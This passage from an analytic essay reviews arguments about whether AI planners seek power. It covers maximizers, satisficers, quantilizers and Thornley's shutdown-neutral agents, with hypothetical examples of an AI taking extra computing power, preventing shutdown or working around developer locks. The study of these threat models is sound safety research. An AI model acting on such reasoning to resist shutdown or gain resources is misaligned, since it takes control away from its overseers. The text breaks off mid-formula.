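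The argument from dominance also assumes that the agent doesn't settle for a plan when it prefers another available one, and that it can carry out the plan it prefers. An expected utility maximizer facing fixed odds meets the second condition because a plan that is best at the start remains best at each later step. An agent that violates independence may change its mind partway through the plan.

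### Options that differ in kind

Inclusion and interiority rarely apply. As Tarsney says, most choices, perhaps all, close off some possibilities that another would have left open. The courier who must give up the back roads to use the private road gains some lotteries and loses others, so neither position's set of lotteries includes the other's.

Tarsney's permuted relations cover some of these cases by ignoring which outcomes an agent can control. If we can relabel the outcomes so that one set of lotteries fits inside another, the larger set counts as more powerful. Suppose the courier's current plan gives an 80 percent chance of noon and a 10 percent chance of each of the other outcomes. Another position offers a wide choice of lotteries, but all of them have close to an 80 percent chance of no delivery. If we swap the labels "noon" and "no delivery", her plan fits inside the wider set,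 so the other position counts as more powerful even though the courier has no use for it.

A random agent might well use it, since it is just as likely to want the parcel lost as to want it delivered early. Tarsney's proofs rely mostly on this symmetry. A random agent is as likely to favor a set of lotteries as its relabeled copy, and the extra lotteries in the wider set can shift the odds only toward that set. With permuted inclusion, they may not shift the odds at all. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can go up and face the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), or go down and choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more power, but an agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, so the odds are even.

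Turner and colleagues rely on a similar symmetry. They show that if state A offers a relabeled copy of everything state B offers, then at least as many ways of swapping rewards between states give A more power than B as give it less. They use a similar theorem about optimal actions to conclude that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run will avoid dying in Pac-Man. The "game over" screen is one final state, and staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach.

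Thorstad objects with a case he calls Dreamland. Suppose designers replace an agent's single shutdown state with a large network of states that it can move between freely but never leave. In each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a relabeled copy of everything outside, so by the same theorem most reward functions make it optimal to enter. If real agents would behave this way, designers could easily remove the danger by building such a network. If real agents would stay out because the dream states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what they would do.

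This objection also applies to Tarsney's permuted relations, but not to inclusion or interiority. Dreamland offers many outcomes, but not the ones available outside, so an agent that wants one of those loses it by going in.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn about an actual agent by swapping its goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he assigns the two outcomes values of 1 and −100. Someone with those values swapped would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do greatly increases the number of swaps that favor crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have had such values. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their theorems count all swaps equally even though some may be more likely than others, since designers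 try to specify good rewards. Tarsney likewise says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

Even if an agent's goals are random, no complete ranking of positions by power can work. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 25 percent, leaving the rest at about 8 percent each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, which guarantees success, to the second, which gives it about a 92 percent chance. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance instead of about 11 percent. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on whether easy-to-please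 or hard-to-please agents are more common, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of their goals.

The trouble is that these two agents need different kinds of power. It does not come from the finer detail of a utility function, because both agents have yes-or-no goals.

Tarsney thinks the incompleteness matters less for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer could do better. Because expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities, near-absolute power is almost as attractive. The prediction that agents will seek power is weaker in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is risky and can rule out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

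The step from absolute to near-absolute power is less secure for a planner with only a ranking of outcomes. Absolute power would guarantee the courier a noon delivery, which dominates everything else. But suppose near-absolute power gives her a 99 percent chance of any outcome she chooses and a 1 percent risk of no delivery. This dominates taking the back roads if they carry a 2 percent risk of no delivery, but not if they are completely safe. Her ranking favors near-absolute power only over alternatives with at least as much risk of the worst outcome. That may include many real alternatives, since few are completely safe, but it has to be checked. A maximizer, by contrast, would accept a small enough extra risk for a better result.

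### Random desires and the choices they favor

Gallow also starts from random desires but finds less reason to expect power-seeking. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, and draws her desire for each possible outcome independently, favoring none in advance. In a single decision with no later choices, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two options, such as an early parcel or a late one.

Gallow does find a bias when there are later choices. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. On the first day she compares that day's prize with the best of the later ones. If there are ten prizes and her desires for them come from the same distribution, the first is her favorite only one time in ten, so she will usually wait. This supports Carlsmith's remark about options, but Gallow denies that a bias toward later choices is a bias toward power or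 survival.

Gallow's example is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play, with a one-in-six risk of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Many possible plans begin with playing and only one begins with the safe option, so if she chooses between whole plans, she will probably play. Tarsney's inclusion relation does not rank the two choices if the outcomes are simply life and death, because playing can never offer certain survival. Gallow adds that a future without humans might also give Sia fewer choices, since other agents tend to force her to make decisions.

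Gallow also differs from Tarsney on what counts as an outcome. Inclusion requires that an agent could reach the same outcomes with or without more power. Gallow thinks that real futures also differ in what the agent did to bring them about, and that Sia may care about this. If she most wants to calculate digits of pi, she may not want to stop calculating to seize resources. Once we treat "noon delivery by the private road" and "noon delivery by the motorway" as different outcomes, neither position includes the other, and the argument from dominance does not apply. We can ignore the difference for a planner that cares only about when parcels arrive. This is an assumption about what the planner's objectives cover, though it does not require a utility function.

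### When an extra option does harm

Sometimes an agent does better with fewer options. Gallow points out that a longer menu takes more time to consider, so it can be rational to prefer a shorter one that someone has selected. An agent with more options than others may also attract resentment and competition. In these cases, adding options changes something besides the menu, so other things are not equal.

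An agent may also have reason to keep an option away from its later self. The risk-weighted courier, for example, did best by naming the motorway before the coin toss, which gave her a risk-weighted utility of about 0.72. But if she can change her route after tails, she will take the back roads, and her prospects before the toss are worth 0.70. She would do better if someone locked in her choice, even though this removes an option. The extra option hurts her because she would use it in a way her earlier self doesn't want, so this doesn't conflict with dominance.

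Gallow gives a stranger case in which even a maximizer of expected utility can prefer to know less. Sia wants only paperclips. Yesterday, a predictor that is never wrong gave her 100 paperclips if it predicted that she would hand one back tomorrow. Today she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Gallow supposes that she follows evidential decision theory, on which an agent picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. If she learns the prediction, she will have no reason to hand one back, so the predictor will have given her nothing. If she doesn't learn it, handing one back is evidence that she received the 100, so she hands one back. She therefore gives up the 90 and expects to end up with 9 paperclips instead of none.

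This is a counterexample to the idea, which Tarsney derived from inclusion, that free information can only help. His result holds in decision trees where the odds of each chance event are fixed in advance. Here the contents of Sia's stock depend on what the predictor foresaw her doing, and what she would do depends on what she knows. An AI system might face a similar situation when people test it and decide what access to give it based on how they predict it would behave.

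### Uncertain goals and uncertain circumstances

The economist David Kreps studied the value of options from the point of view of the agent that has them. In 1979 he proved a theorem about preferences between menus, which are sets of options to choose from later. He assumed that the agent can rank all menus, that it never ranks a menu below a smaller one contained in it, and that if adding some options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains it brings none either. Such an agent behaves as if it gave each menu *M* the value

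V(*M*) = Σ max U(*x*, *s*),

where the sum runs over possible future tastes *s*, and for each of them the agent picks the option *x* in *M* that suits it best. In other words, it values flexibility as though it did not yet know what it would want.

The sum in Kreps's theorem has nearly the same form as Turner and colleagues' definition of power, which averages the best attainable result over many possible goals. But in Kreps's theorem the agent is uncertain about its own future tastes, while an observer who applies Turner and colleagues' average to an AI system may be the only one uncertain about the system's goal. For an agent that knows what it wants and what each option will lead to, the sum has only one term, so the agent gains from a new option only if that option is better than every option it already had.

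Kreps derived a utility function rather than assuming one, but he did assume a complete ranking of menus. This is a strong assumption for a planner with only a ranking of outcomes. For example, a courier who can't compare the motorway with the back roads may also be unable to compare a menu that contains one with a menu that contains the other.

A planner with a settled goal can still have a reason to keep its options open, because it may not know what will happen. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, imagine two people taking a bus to the airport, only one of whom could pay for a taxi if the bus broke down. That person has more of what they call goal-robust power, the ability to achieve a given goal in varied circumstances. They think any capable planner with a distant goal will generally want it. They distinguish it from goal-agnostic power, usefulness for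 the many goals an observer thinks an agent might have, and from control over resources that matter to people.

Goal-robust power is worth having under few assumptions about the planner's objective. Money for a taxi improves someone's chance of catching a flight, and they need only prefer success to failure for it to be worth having. But the best way to prepare depends on the goal. The president of the United States controls enormous resources, yet the office would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. Levinstein and Rushing expect that most people would accept an easy $10 million and that many would turn down the presidency. They consider it predictable that an advanced AI would seek goal-robust power, but much less clear that it would seek control over resources. They put the probability that it would pursue power in a way that threatens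 humanity's existence at about 25 percent.

Having more options does not always take power away from others. Tarsney describes a group of friends who all want mushrooms and green peppers on their pizza, and who are so deferential that any one of them could change the order just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting their choice only if the others could not block it.

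## Objectives that can be met well enough

A wider choice of plans is useful to an agent that takes a better plan whenever it sees one. Carlsmith's definition of planning also covers agents that don't, such as the courier who takes the first road that gets her to her destination before nightfall. If she already has such a road, it isn't obvious why she would want another, let alone take trouble or risks to get one.

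In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon questioned whether real people resemble the "economic man" of traditional theory, who can calculate which available action leads to the outcome he most prefers. Simon proposed that people satisfice instead. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) defines this as searching for an option that meets an aspiration level, without trying to optimize. It reports that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the odds are known, but can do very well when they are uncertain.

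To predict what a satisficer will do, we need to know how it chooses when several plans are good enough. One kind searches through plans in some order and stops at the first adequate one. Another finds all the adequate plans and picks one at random.

A satisficer's threshold may be a level of expected utility, but it can also be a probability of success, which doesn't require utilities. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) describes a learning method of this second kind by Reverdy and colleagues. The method stops exploring once its chosen option meets a set level with at least a set probability.

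A threshold on probability can settle choices that a ranking of outcomes leaves open. The courier's ranking did not determine whether she should give up the back roads for a private road that is open four days in five. She keeps the back roads if she requires a 90 percent chance of delivery by evening, but if she requires a 75 percent chance of delivery by noon, only the private road meets the requirement. She can decide this way without putting a number on how good an evening delivery is. But she may settle for a plan that another plan dominates.

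### Four plans and a threshold

Suppose an AI system has a single goal, which it either achieves or doesn't, and four plans for achieving it.

| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ask for permission at each step | 0.80 |
| Work within its limits | 0.90 |
| Take extra computing power | 0.97 |
| Take extra computing power and prevent shutdown | 0.99 |

A maximizer takes the last plan. What a satisficer does depends on its threshold and on how it chooses among adequate plans.

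| Threshold | Chance that a random satisficer takes a power-gaining plan | Choice of a satisficer that considers the modest plans first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1/2 | ask for permission |
| 0.85 | 2/3 | work within its limits |
| 0.95 | 1 | take extra computing power |
| 0.98 | 1 | take it and prevent shutdown |

At a threshold of 0.95, neither modest plan is good enough, so every satisficer that can meet its threshold gains power. A norm that only requires agents to take necessary means will then also require them to gain power. An agent could achieve the goal without power, but it needs power to be 95 percent sure of achieving it.

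At lower thresholds, a satisficer that considers the modest plans first is safe only because of its search order. If it started from the bottom of the list, it would prevent shutdown at any threshold up to 0.99. The random satisficer is safe only some of the time. If it faces the same choice in ten separate tasks with a threshold of 0.75, the chance that it never takes a power-gaining plan is 1 in 1,024.

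The random satisficer's choices also depend on how we count plans. Suppose it could take the computing power from any of nine places, and we count each as a separate plan. At a threshold of 0.75 it now has twelve adequate plans, ten of which gain power, so it gains power 83 percent of the time even though its goal hasn't changed.

Some systems will satisfice on one goal while optimizing another. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that must meet a service obligation well enough in one respect and as well as possible in another. A system that chooses the cheapest plan with at least a 0.75 chance of success may well ask for permission, but one that chooses the fastest such plan may not wait for an answer. The threshold limits how much the system does for one objective, but the other can still give it a reason to gain power.

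### Whether a satisficer would become a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to change its own software is about as dangerous as a maximizer. A maximizer of *U* always makes the decision with the highest expected *U*, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. So, unless other agents penalize maximizers,

E(*U*, given an agent that maximizes *U*) ≥ E(*U*, given an agent that satisfices *U*).

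A satisficer that has found a complicated strategy for meeting its threshold could also meet it by turning itself into a maximizer, which may be easier for a self-improving system. Armstrong concluded that we would need very well programmed rules to stop satisficers from doing some variant of this.

The argument shows only that becoming a maximizer is often an adequate plan, which is weaker than the title's claim. Suppose we add this plan to the other four, and the new maximizer would then prevent shutdown with a 0.99 chance of success. At a threshold of 0.75, the random satisficer has five adequate plans and converts itself one time in five. A satisficer that considers asking for permission first chooses that plan and never considers conversion. It has no reason to become a maximizer, though it wouldn't object to becoming one. Armstrong's point about ease matters because a satisficer that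 considers the simplest plans first might reach conversion early.

A commenter on Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to become a maximizer. Sally wants paperclips and has a target of 9. She enters a game show where she gets 8 paperclips if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she declines them, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected number before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target, whereas as a maximizer she would decline them and get 10, so her expected number would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

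Sally's problem is that she applies her threshold again at each step. She could solve it by committing to refuse the 9 paperclips, just as the risk-weighted courier could do better by committing to her route. A satisficer that chose a whole strategy at the start and kept to it would also avoid the problem. In this game it would act like a maximizer, because only the best strategy meets the target. If several strategies met the target, it could still choose among them in its usual way, as another commenter noted.

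Armstrong's satisficer is different from a maximizer whose utility function stops rising at the target, although some commenters objected that they are the same. His satisficer accepts any plan with an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, including a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which averages 10. An agent that gives no value to paperclips beyond the ninth would reject that gamble. But because it is still a maximizer, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it would prevent shutdown if given the four plans. For the power-seeking argument, an agent is a satisficer only if it can settle for a plan that might fail, however modest its goal.

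An agent that is content with a plan can also behave strangely if designers require it never to let its expected utility fall below the threshold. One reply on the same page points out that the agent could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, since without new information its estimate would never fall.

A satisficer that never changes its own code can still build a maximizer to meet its objective. The maximizer may keep gathering resources, unsupervised, after the objective has been met well enough for the satisficer. At a threshold of 0.75, building a maximizer is also just one of several adequate plans, but its effects could last much longer than those of the others.

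### Decision procedures that can be redirected

There may be more ways to gain power than to do without it, as in the example with nine sources of computing power, and this would be a general reason to expect power-seeking. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli turn this idea into a theorem that covers satisficers as well as maximizers.

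They consider any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a utility function, and gives a probability of ending up in each of two sets of outcomes, *A* and *B*. A setting assigns values to items, and we can rearrange it by swapping those values around. The procedure is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B* if we can find *n* rearrangements that meet three conditions whenever they are applied to a setting that makes *A* more likely than *B*:

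- Each one produces a setting that makes *B* more likely than *A*.
- The new setting is among those we allow.
- Different rearrangements never lead to the same new setting, even if they start from different ones.

If a procedure is *n*-retargetable, then at least *n* times as many rearrangements of any setting favor *B* as favor *A*. To prove this by counting, suppose *m* of the rearranged settings favor *A*. Each of the *n* rearrangements turns these into *m* settings that favor *B*, and the resulting groups don't overlap, so at least *n* × *m* settings favor *B*.

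Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. *A* contains only death, and *B* contains the two fruits. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. We can use these assignments to compare a maximizer with a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

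| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | dies | equally likely to die or survive |
| 10, 0, 5 | dies | equally likely to die or survive |
| 5, 10, 0 | survives | equally likely to die or survive |
| 5, 0, 10 | survives | equally likely to die or survive |
| 0, 10, 5 | survives | survives |
| 0, 5, 10 | survives | survives |

For the maximizer, swapping the utility of death with that of either fruit turns a setting that favors death into one that favors survival. There are two such swaps, so at least twice as many settings must favor survival, and the table shows four against two. For the satisficer, two settings favor survival, none favors death, and four are ties. The theorem holds for it, but most of the settings favor neither side. (A caption in the paper gives two-thirds as the share that favor survival for satisficers too, but the paper's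 own figures show one-third.)

"Most" in this theorem therefore refers to rearrangements of a setting, each counted equally, and leaves out ties. Thorstad's objection to swapping an agent's values also applies here. If we rule out some rearrangements as implausible, the second condition may fail, and so may the conclusion.

The result also depends on whether we can retarget the procedure between actions or between final outcomes. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player begins on a platform with five possible actions. Suppose every action except climbing down the ladder leads to death. A procedure we can retarget between actions will choose one of the four fatal actions for most settings. A procedure we can retarget between final outcomes will usually climb down, because survival makes many more outcomes possible. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first procedure less worrying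 but also less useful, since people want AI systems they can direct toward outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable in this sense. DQN, an early method for training systems to play games, explored too little to leave the game's first room, so changing the reward for distant objects had no effect on where its player went. A method that could explore three more rooms would respond to such changes. If it trained a player to stay in the first room for a key, swapping the key's reward with that of a sword elsewhere would make it train the player to leave instead. They speculate that training will similarly become able to produce systems that seek power in the real world, once it can find the complicated sequences of actions this would take.

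### Often chosen, or worth having

The theorem implies that an agent will often end up in the larger set, but not that anything in the set is valuable to the agent. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for an agent that always picks the lottery with the *lowest* expected utility, and they also count a procedure that picks an outcome at random, regardless of utility, as retargetable. In the Pac-Man example, the random procedure survives two-thirds of the time, and the satisficer and the maximizer do too when averaged over the six settings. This is because the three outcomes play symmetrical roles, so each procedure reaches each outcome one time in three on average.

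The theorem uses very few of a utility function's properties. A setting can be a number from 1 to 6, where one number results in death and the other five in survival. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer has expected utilities, but the proof uses only the fact that swapping them changes its choice. In place of a utility function, the theorem assumes a symmetry between settings, which is an assumption about the range of possible agents rather than how any one of them plans.

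To see why value still matters, suppose developers lock the extra computing power, lowering both power-gaining plans' chance of success to 0.70. A random satisficer with a threshold of 0.75 drops those plans, chooses between the modest ones, and is no worse off. But a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 now has no adequate plan, so it has a reason to look for ways around the lock. Power is valuable to a satisficer only when it would otherwise fall short of its threshold, and then only if the extra power closes the gap.

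Someone worried about harm may need to know only how often a system seeks power. A system that takes over a data center because it happened to pick that plan from among the adequate ones does as much damage, at least at first, as a system that had a reason to take it over. The two differ in how they respond when people try to stop them. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that seek power because it promotes their objectives, and a random satisficer fits that description only when its modest plans are not good enough.

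### Goals that fit an agent's training

Training makes some settings much more likely than others, so counting all rearrangements could be misleading. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that are consistent with how an agent acted in training. They call a reward function training-compatible if the agent's action in every situation it met in training was the best one under that function.

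Several goals can pass this test. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the training levels, so an agent that learned to reach the coin would have acted the same as one that learned to reach the end. When testers put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that the agent enters a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to other new states, some of which it can visit repeatedly. Suppose its goal makes shutdown the best choice. The agent would collect the reward for shutdown only once but could collect the reward for a revisitable state many times, so the reward for shutdown must be higher. If we swap these two rewards, the agent does better by staying on. The agent met neither state in training, so the new goal fits its training just as well as the old one. With *n* states that work for this swap, at least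 *n* goals make staying on the best choice for each goal that makes shutdown the best choice. If there are nine such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least 90 percent of the goals.

This result covers training, but it relies more heavily on a utility function than the theorem it builds on. It treats the agent's goal as a reward for each state, assumes that the agent maximizes the total reward, and gives high weight to later rewards. A satisficer would have no need to stay on if one visit to the shutdown state were good enough for it.

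The result also depends on rewards never being negative. If every state, including shutdown, had a negative reward, the agent would receive shutdown's reward once and any other state's repeatedly. If it gave enough weight to later rewards, shutdown would then be its best choice, and no swap would change that. The result further assumes that the agent is equally likely to learn any compatible goal and that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it knew from training. If developers had included shutdown in the training, the swap might produce a goal that no longer fitted the training.

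### Sampling from ordinary plans

An agent can also stop short of maximizing by choosing among plans that people would ordinarily use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarizes one such proposal, the quantilizer, by Jessica Taylor, whose own paper came out in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top part of the distribution, such as the top tenth, keeping the relative weights.

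Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution, and *q* the fraction that the quantilizer samples from. Restricting the choice to a fraction *q* multiplies the probability of whatever remains by 1/*q*, so the quantilizer's probability *Q*(*a*) satisfies

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Suppose 1 plan in 10,000 in the base distribution is harmful, and the quantilizer samples from the top tenth. In the worst case, every harmful plan has high expected utility and lands in the top tenth. The risk is then (1/10,000)/(1/10), or 1 in 1,000. If the quantilizer samples from the top hundredth, the bound rises to 1 in 100. If it samples from the top ten-thousandth, the bound reaches 1 and gives no protection.

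In the four-plan example, suppose that people in the system's position would work within limits 40 percent of the time, take one of the power-gaining plans 1 time in 10,000, and otherwise ask for permission. The top tenth of this distribution contains the two power-gaining plans, and the rest of it is working within limits. The quantilizer therefore gains power 1 time in 1,000 and has about a 90 percent chance of success. If the base distribution weighted the four plans equally, the top tenth would contain only the plan that prevents shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilizers with this kind of base distribution. So the protection comes from a base distribution in which power-gaining plans are rare, and without one a quantilizer can behave exactly like a maximizer.

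This also partly answers Armstrong. Building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice, but if people would almost never do it, a quantilizer will rarely do it either.

MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly when they have to choose repeatedly. Suppose some harm requires three steps, each of which a person would independently take 1 time in 100. People would then cause the harm once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that chooses a whole plan from the top tenth causes it at most once in 100,000. But if it chooses each step separately from the top tenth, it may take each harmful step 1 time in 10, and so cause the harm 1 time in 1,000.

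In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) studied what happens when the score a system works toward leaves out things its designers care about. If these omissions can only make an action worse than its score indicates, and the average loss from them is *k* in the base distribution, then a quantilizer's average loss is at most *k*/*q*. The guarantee fails when actions can also have large benefits that aren't included in the score. Suppose half of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden harm of 100. These effects average to zero, but the top tenth of actions by score might contain only the harmful ones.

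Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, although the real aim was to move forward without falling. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better by the real aim than systems trained to maximize the score. But only one quantilizer, which sampled from the top hundredth in the hopping task, clearly did better than plain imitation of human players. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

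For AI systems, the base distribution would probably come from a model trained to imitate people, and this weakens the protection. Developers of language models often use a related safeguard, a penalty for moving far from a base model that predicts human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that this penalty can be a weak limit in new situations even if the base model is an ideal imitator. Because the imitator has not seen what people do in those situations, it can't rule out actions they would never take, and a system seeking reward can exploit that uncertainty. More training data reduces the problem only very slowly. Cohen and his coauthors also trained a language model with such a penalty and found that it exploited its base model in this way, with bad but not catastrophic results. The same uncertainty would affect a quantilizer.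 If people would choose a harmful plan 1 time in 10,000 but the imitator puts it at 1 in 100, the upper bound on the chance that a quantilizer sampling from the top tenth of plans picks it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The researchers propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody yet has a practical version to test.

### Agents that fall short of their target

Recent work on satisficing has looked at what agents do before they find an adequate option. Shinriki and colleagues study a learning rule for an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown chances of reward. It gives each action the value

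*I* = ρ(*r* − *S*),

where *r* is the action's average reward so far, *S* is the target level, and ρ is the share of past trials that the agent has spent on that action. The agent always takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose the agent has tried one action 90 times with an average reward of 0.7, and another 10 times with an average of 0.6. If its target is 0.65, the familiar action scores 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the other −0.005, so it stays with the familiar one. If its target is 0.8, the scores are −0.09 and −0.02, so it switches to the other, even though that action's average reward is lower. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025), which builds on the same rule, describes how the agent stops exploring as soon as it finds an action above its target. Shinriki and colleagues compare this with foraging animals, which tend to prefer unpredictable food sources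 when they expect to get less than they need and reliable ones when they expect to get enough.

The rule also makes an agent return to actions it has abandoned. We can rewrite it so that the agent estimates each action's reward as

(1 − ρ)*S* + ρ*r*.

As an action's share of the trials falls, its estimate moves toward the target. With a target of 0.8, an action that averaged 0.2 over ten trials gets an estimate of 0.5 if those ten are half of all trials, and 0.794 if they are 1% of them. The agent keeps all its data but gives the bad results less and less weight.

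If no action can reach the target, the agent never settles on one. In simulations, Shinriki and colleagues found that adjusting the target in light of the evidence reduced the agent's losses. The tasks were simple, and no action in them brought power, but a planner that never settled would be a concern. If its target were 0.95 and the modest plans it knew fell short, it would keep trying unfamiliar ones, and the first to meet the target would be taking extra computing power. Lowering the target to 0.85 would let it settle for a plan that kept within its limits.

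Developers can also raise a target. *Designing for Accountable Agents* points out that thresholds may have to change as people learn more about what agents can do or find that existing standards were badly set. If the developers in the four-plan example see the system succeed nine times in ten and raise the standard to 0.95, they rule out the last adequate plan that does not involve gaining power.

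## Objectives with no common scale, and limits on means

A satisficer may settle for less than the best plan, but it can still compare every plan with its threshold, whereas some planners can't compare everything they care about. Suppose the courier cares about both delivery speed and the parcel's condition, but has no rate at which she would trade one for the other. Other planners can compare their plans but refuse to use certain means. Either feature might allow a capable AI system to pursue objectives without seeking power.

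### How a gap differs from a tie

Let A be an evening delivery with the parcel intact, and B a noon delivery with a dented box. The courier has no preference between them. A+ is the same as A except that the parcel arrives half an hour earlier, so she prefers A+ to A.

If she is indifferent between A and B, she finds them equally good, and any improvement to one breaks the tie. But she may instead have a gap in her preferences, because half an hour is too little to settle how speed compares with condition.

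| Pair | If A and B are tied | If there is a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | prefers A+ | prefers A+ |
| A and B | no preference | no preference |
| A+ and B | prefers A+ | no preference |

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. An agent that prefers neither of two options is indifferent between them if every improvement or worsening of either one creates a preference, and has a preferential gap if some improvement or worsening does not. A large enough improvement may still create a preference where there was a gap. For example, the courier would choose the intact parcel over the dented box if the intact parcel could arrive at five past noon.

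No utility function fits these preferences. It would have to give A and B equal utility, because she prefers neither to the other. Since A+ has more utility than A, it would then also have more than B, but she doesn't prefer A+ to B.

A gap removes a reason to gain power only when the power would move the agent across the gap. If the courier expects A, she has no reason to pay for a private road that would give her B, but she does have a reason to pay for one that would give her A+. The courier who had only a ranking of outcomes had gaps between lotteries, so a wider set of options was not always worth paying for.

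### An agent that does not care when it shuts down

Thornley wants to leave a gap in an agent's preferences that would remove its reason to resist shutdown. *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier statement of the idea, describes the task as creating agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

Thornley proved that ordinary preferences make it difficult to design an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains, his theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent does not care about interference with the button as such. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen while the button is unpressed, it will try to keep it from being pressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen after the button is pressed, it will try to press it. An indifferent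 agent would do neither, but one extra paperclip could break the tie, whereas a gap in the agent's preferences could survive many such changes.

He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is the whole course of events up to shutdown, and its length is the time until the agent receives the shutdown signal. An agent that wants paperclips could prefer making five in two steps to making four in two steps, but it would have no preference between making five in two steps and making five hundred in ten.

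Thornley argues that such an agent won't choose at random whether to resist if resisting means giving something up. A competent agent, he says, never treats a shutdown time as impossible if some evidence could later support it. Both early and late shutdown therefore remain possible whether or not the agent resists. Resisting only changes their probabilities, and the agent won't give anything up for that change. Suppose a wheel decides which free ice cream you get, and you have no preference between the flavors. If the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, you will refuse.

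In Thornley's main example, resisting shutdown costs the agent one paperclip.

| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting gives it 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, compared with 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for allowing it. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip in both cases. He calls this property neutrality. It applies whenever resisting leaves the agent worse off for some length and no better off for any other. He expects this to be true almost always, because resisting uses resources.

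In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. You will be richer if you don't pay, whether or not you go to jail, but it doesn't follow that you shouldn't pay, because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which someone pays $10 to protect a car's windshield. Paying makes sense because the owner would rather pay and have an intact windshield than not pay and have a smashed one. Thornley's agent doesn't prefer a longer trajectory with two paperclips to a shorter one with one paperclip, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

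That reply seems right, but it does not answer Thorstad's complaint that people will often want an agent to prefer the longer trajectory. He describes a simulated game in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game from two moves to five. An ordinary agent learns to extend the game and collect more coins, but a neutral one extends it only some of the time. We can make the neutral agent's loss as large as we like by adding coins available only in the longer game. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax, meaning performance given up for safety.

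### How much of the utility function comes back

Neutrality leaves open many ordinary choices that a useful agent has to be able to make. Suppose the agent wants to increase its user's bank balance and can either earn $1 now or invest the time and earn $3 at the next step. Investing is better unless the agent is shut down before that step.

Thornley therefore assumes that the agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when it compares lotteries of any one length. He also gives it a common scale for comparing gains at different lengths, and adds conditions on how its preferences fit together. Together with neutrality, these imply that it chooses the option *X* with the highest value of

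Σ *u*ₗ(*X*ₗ),

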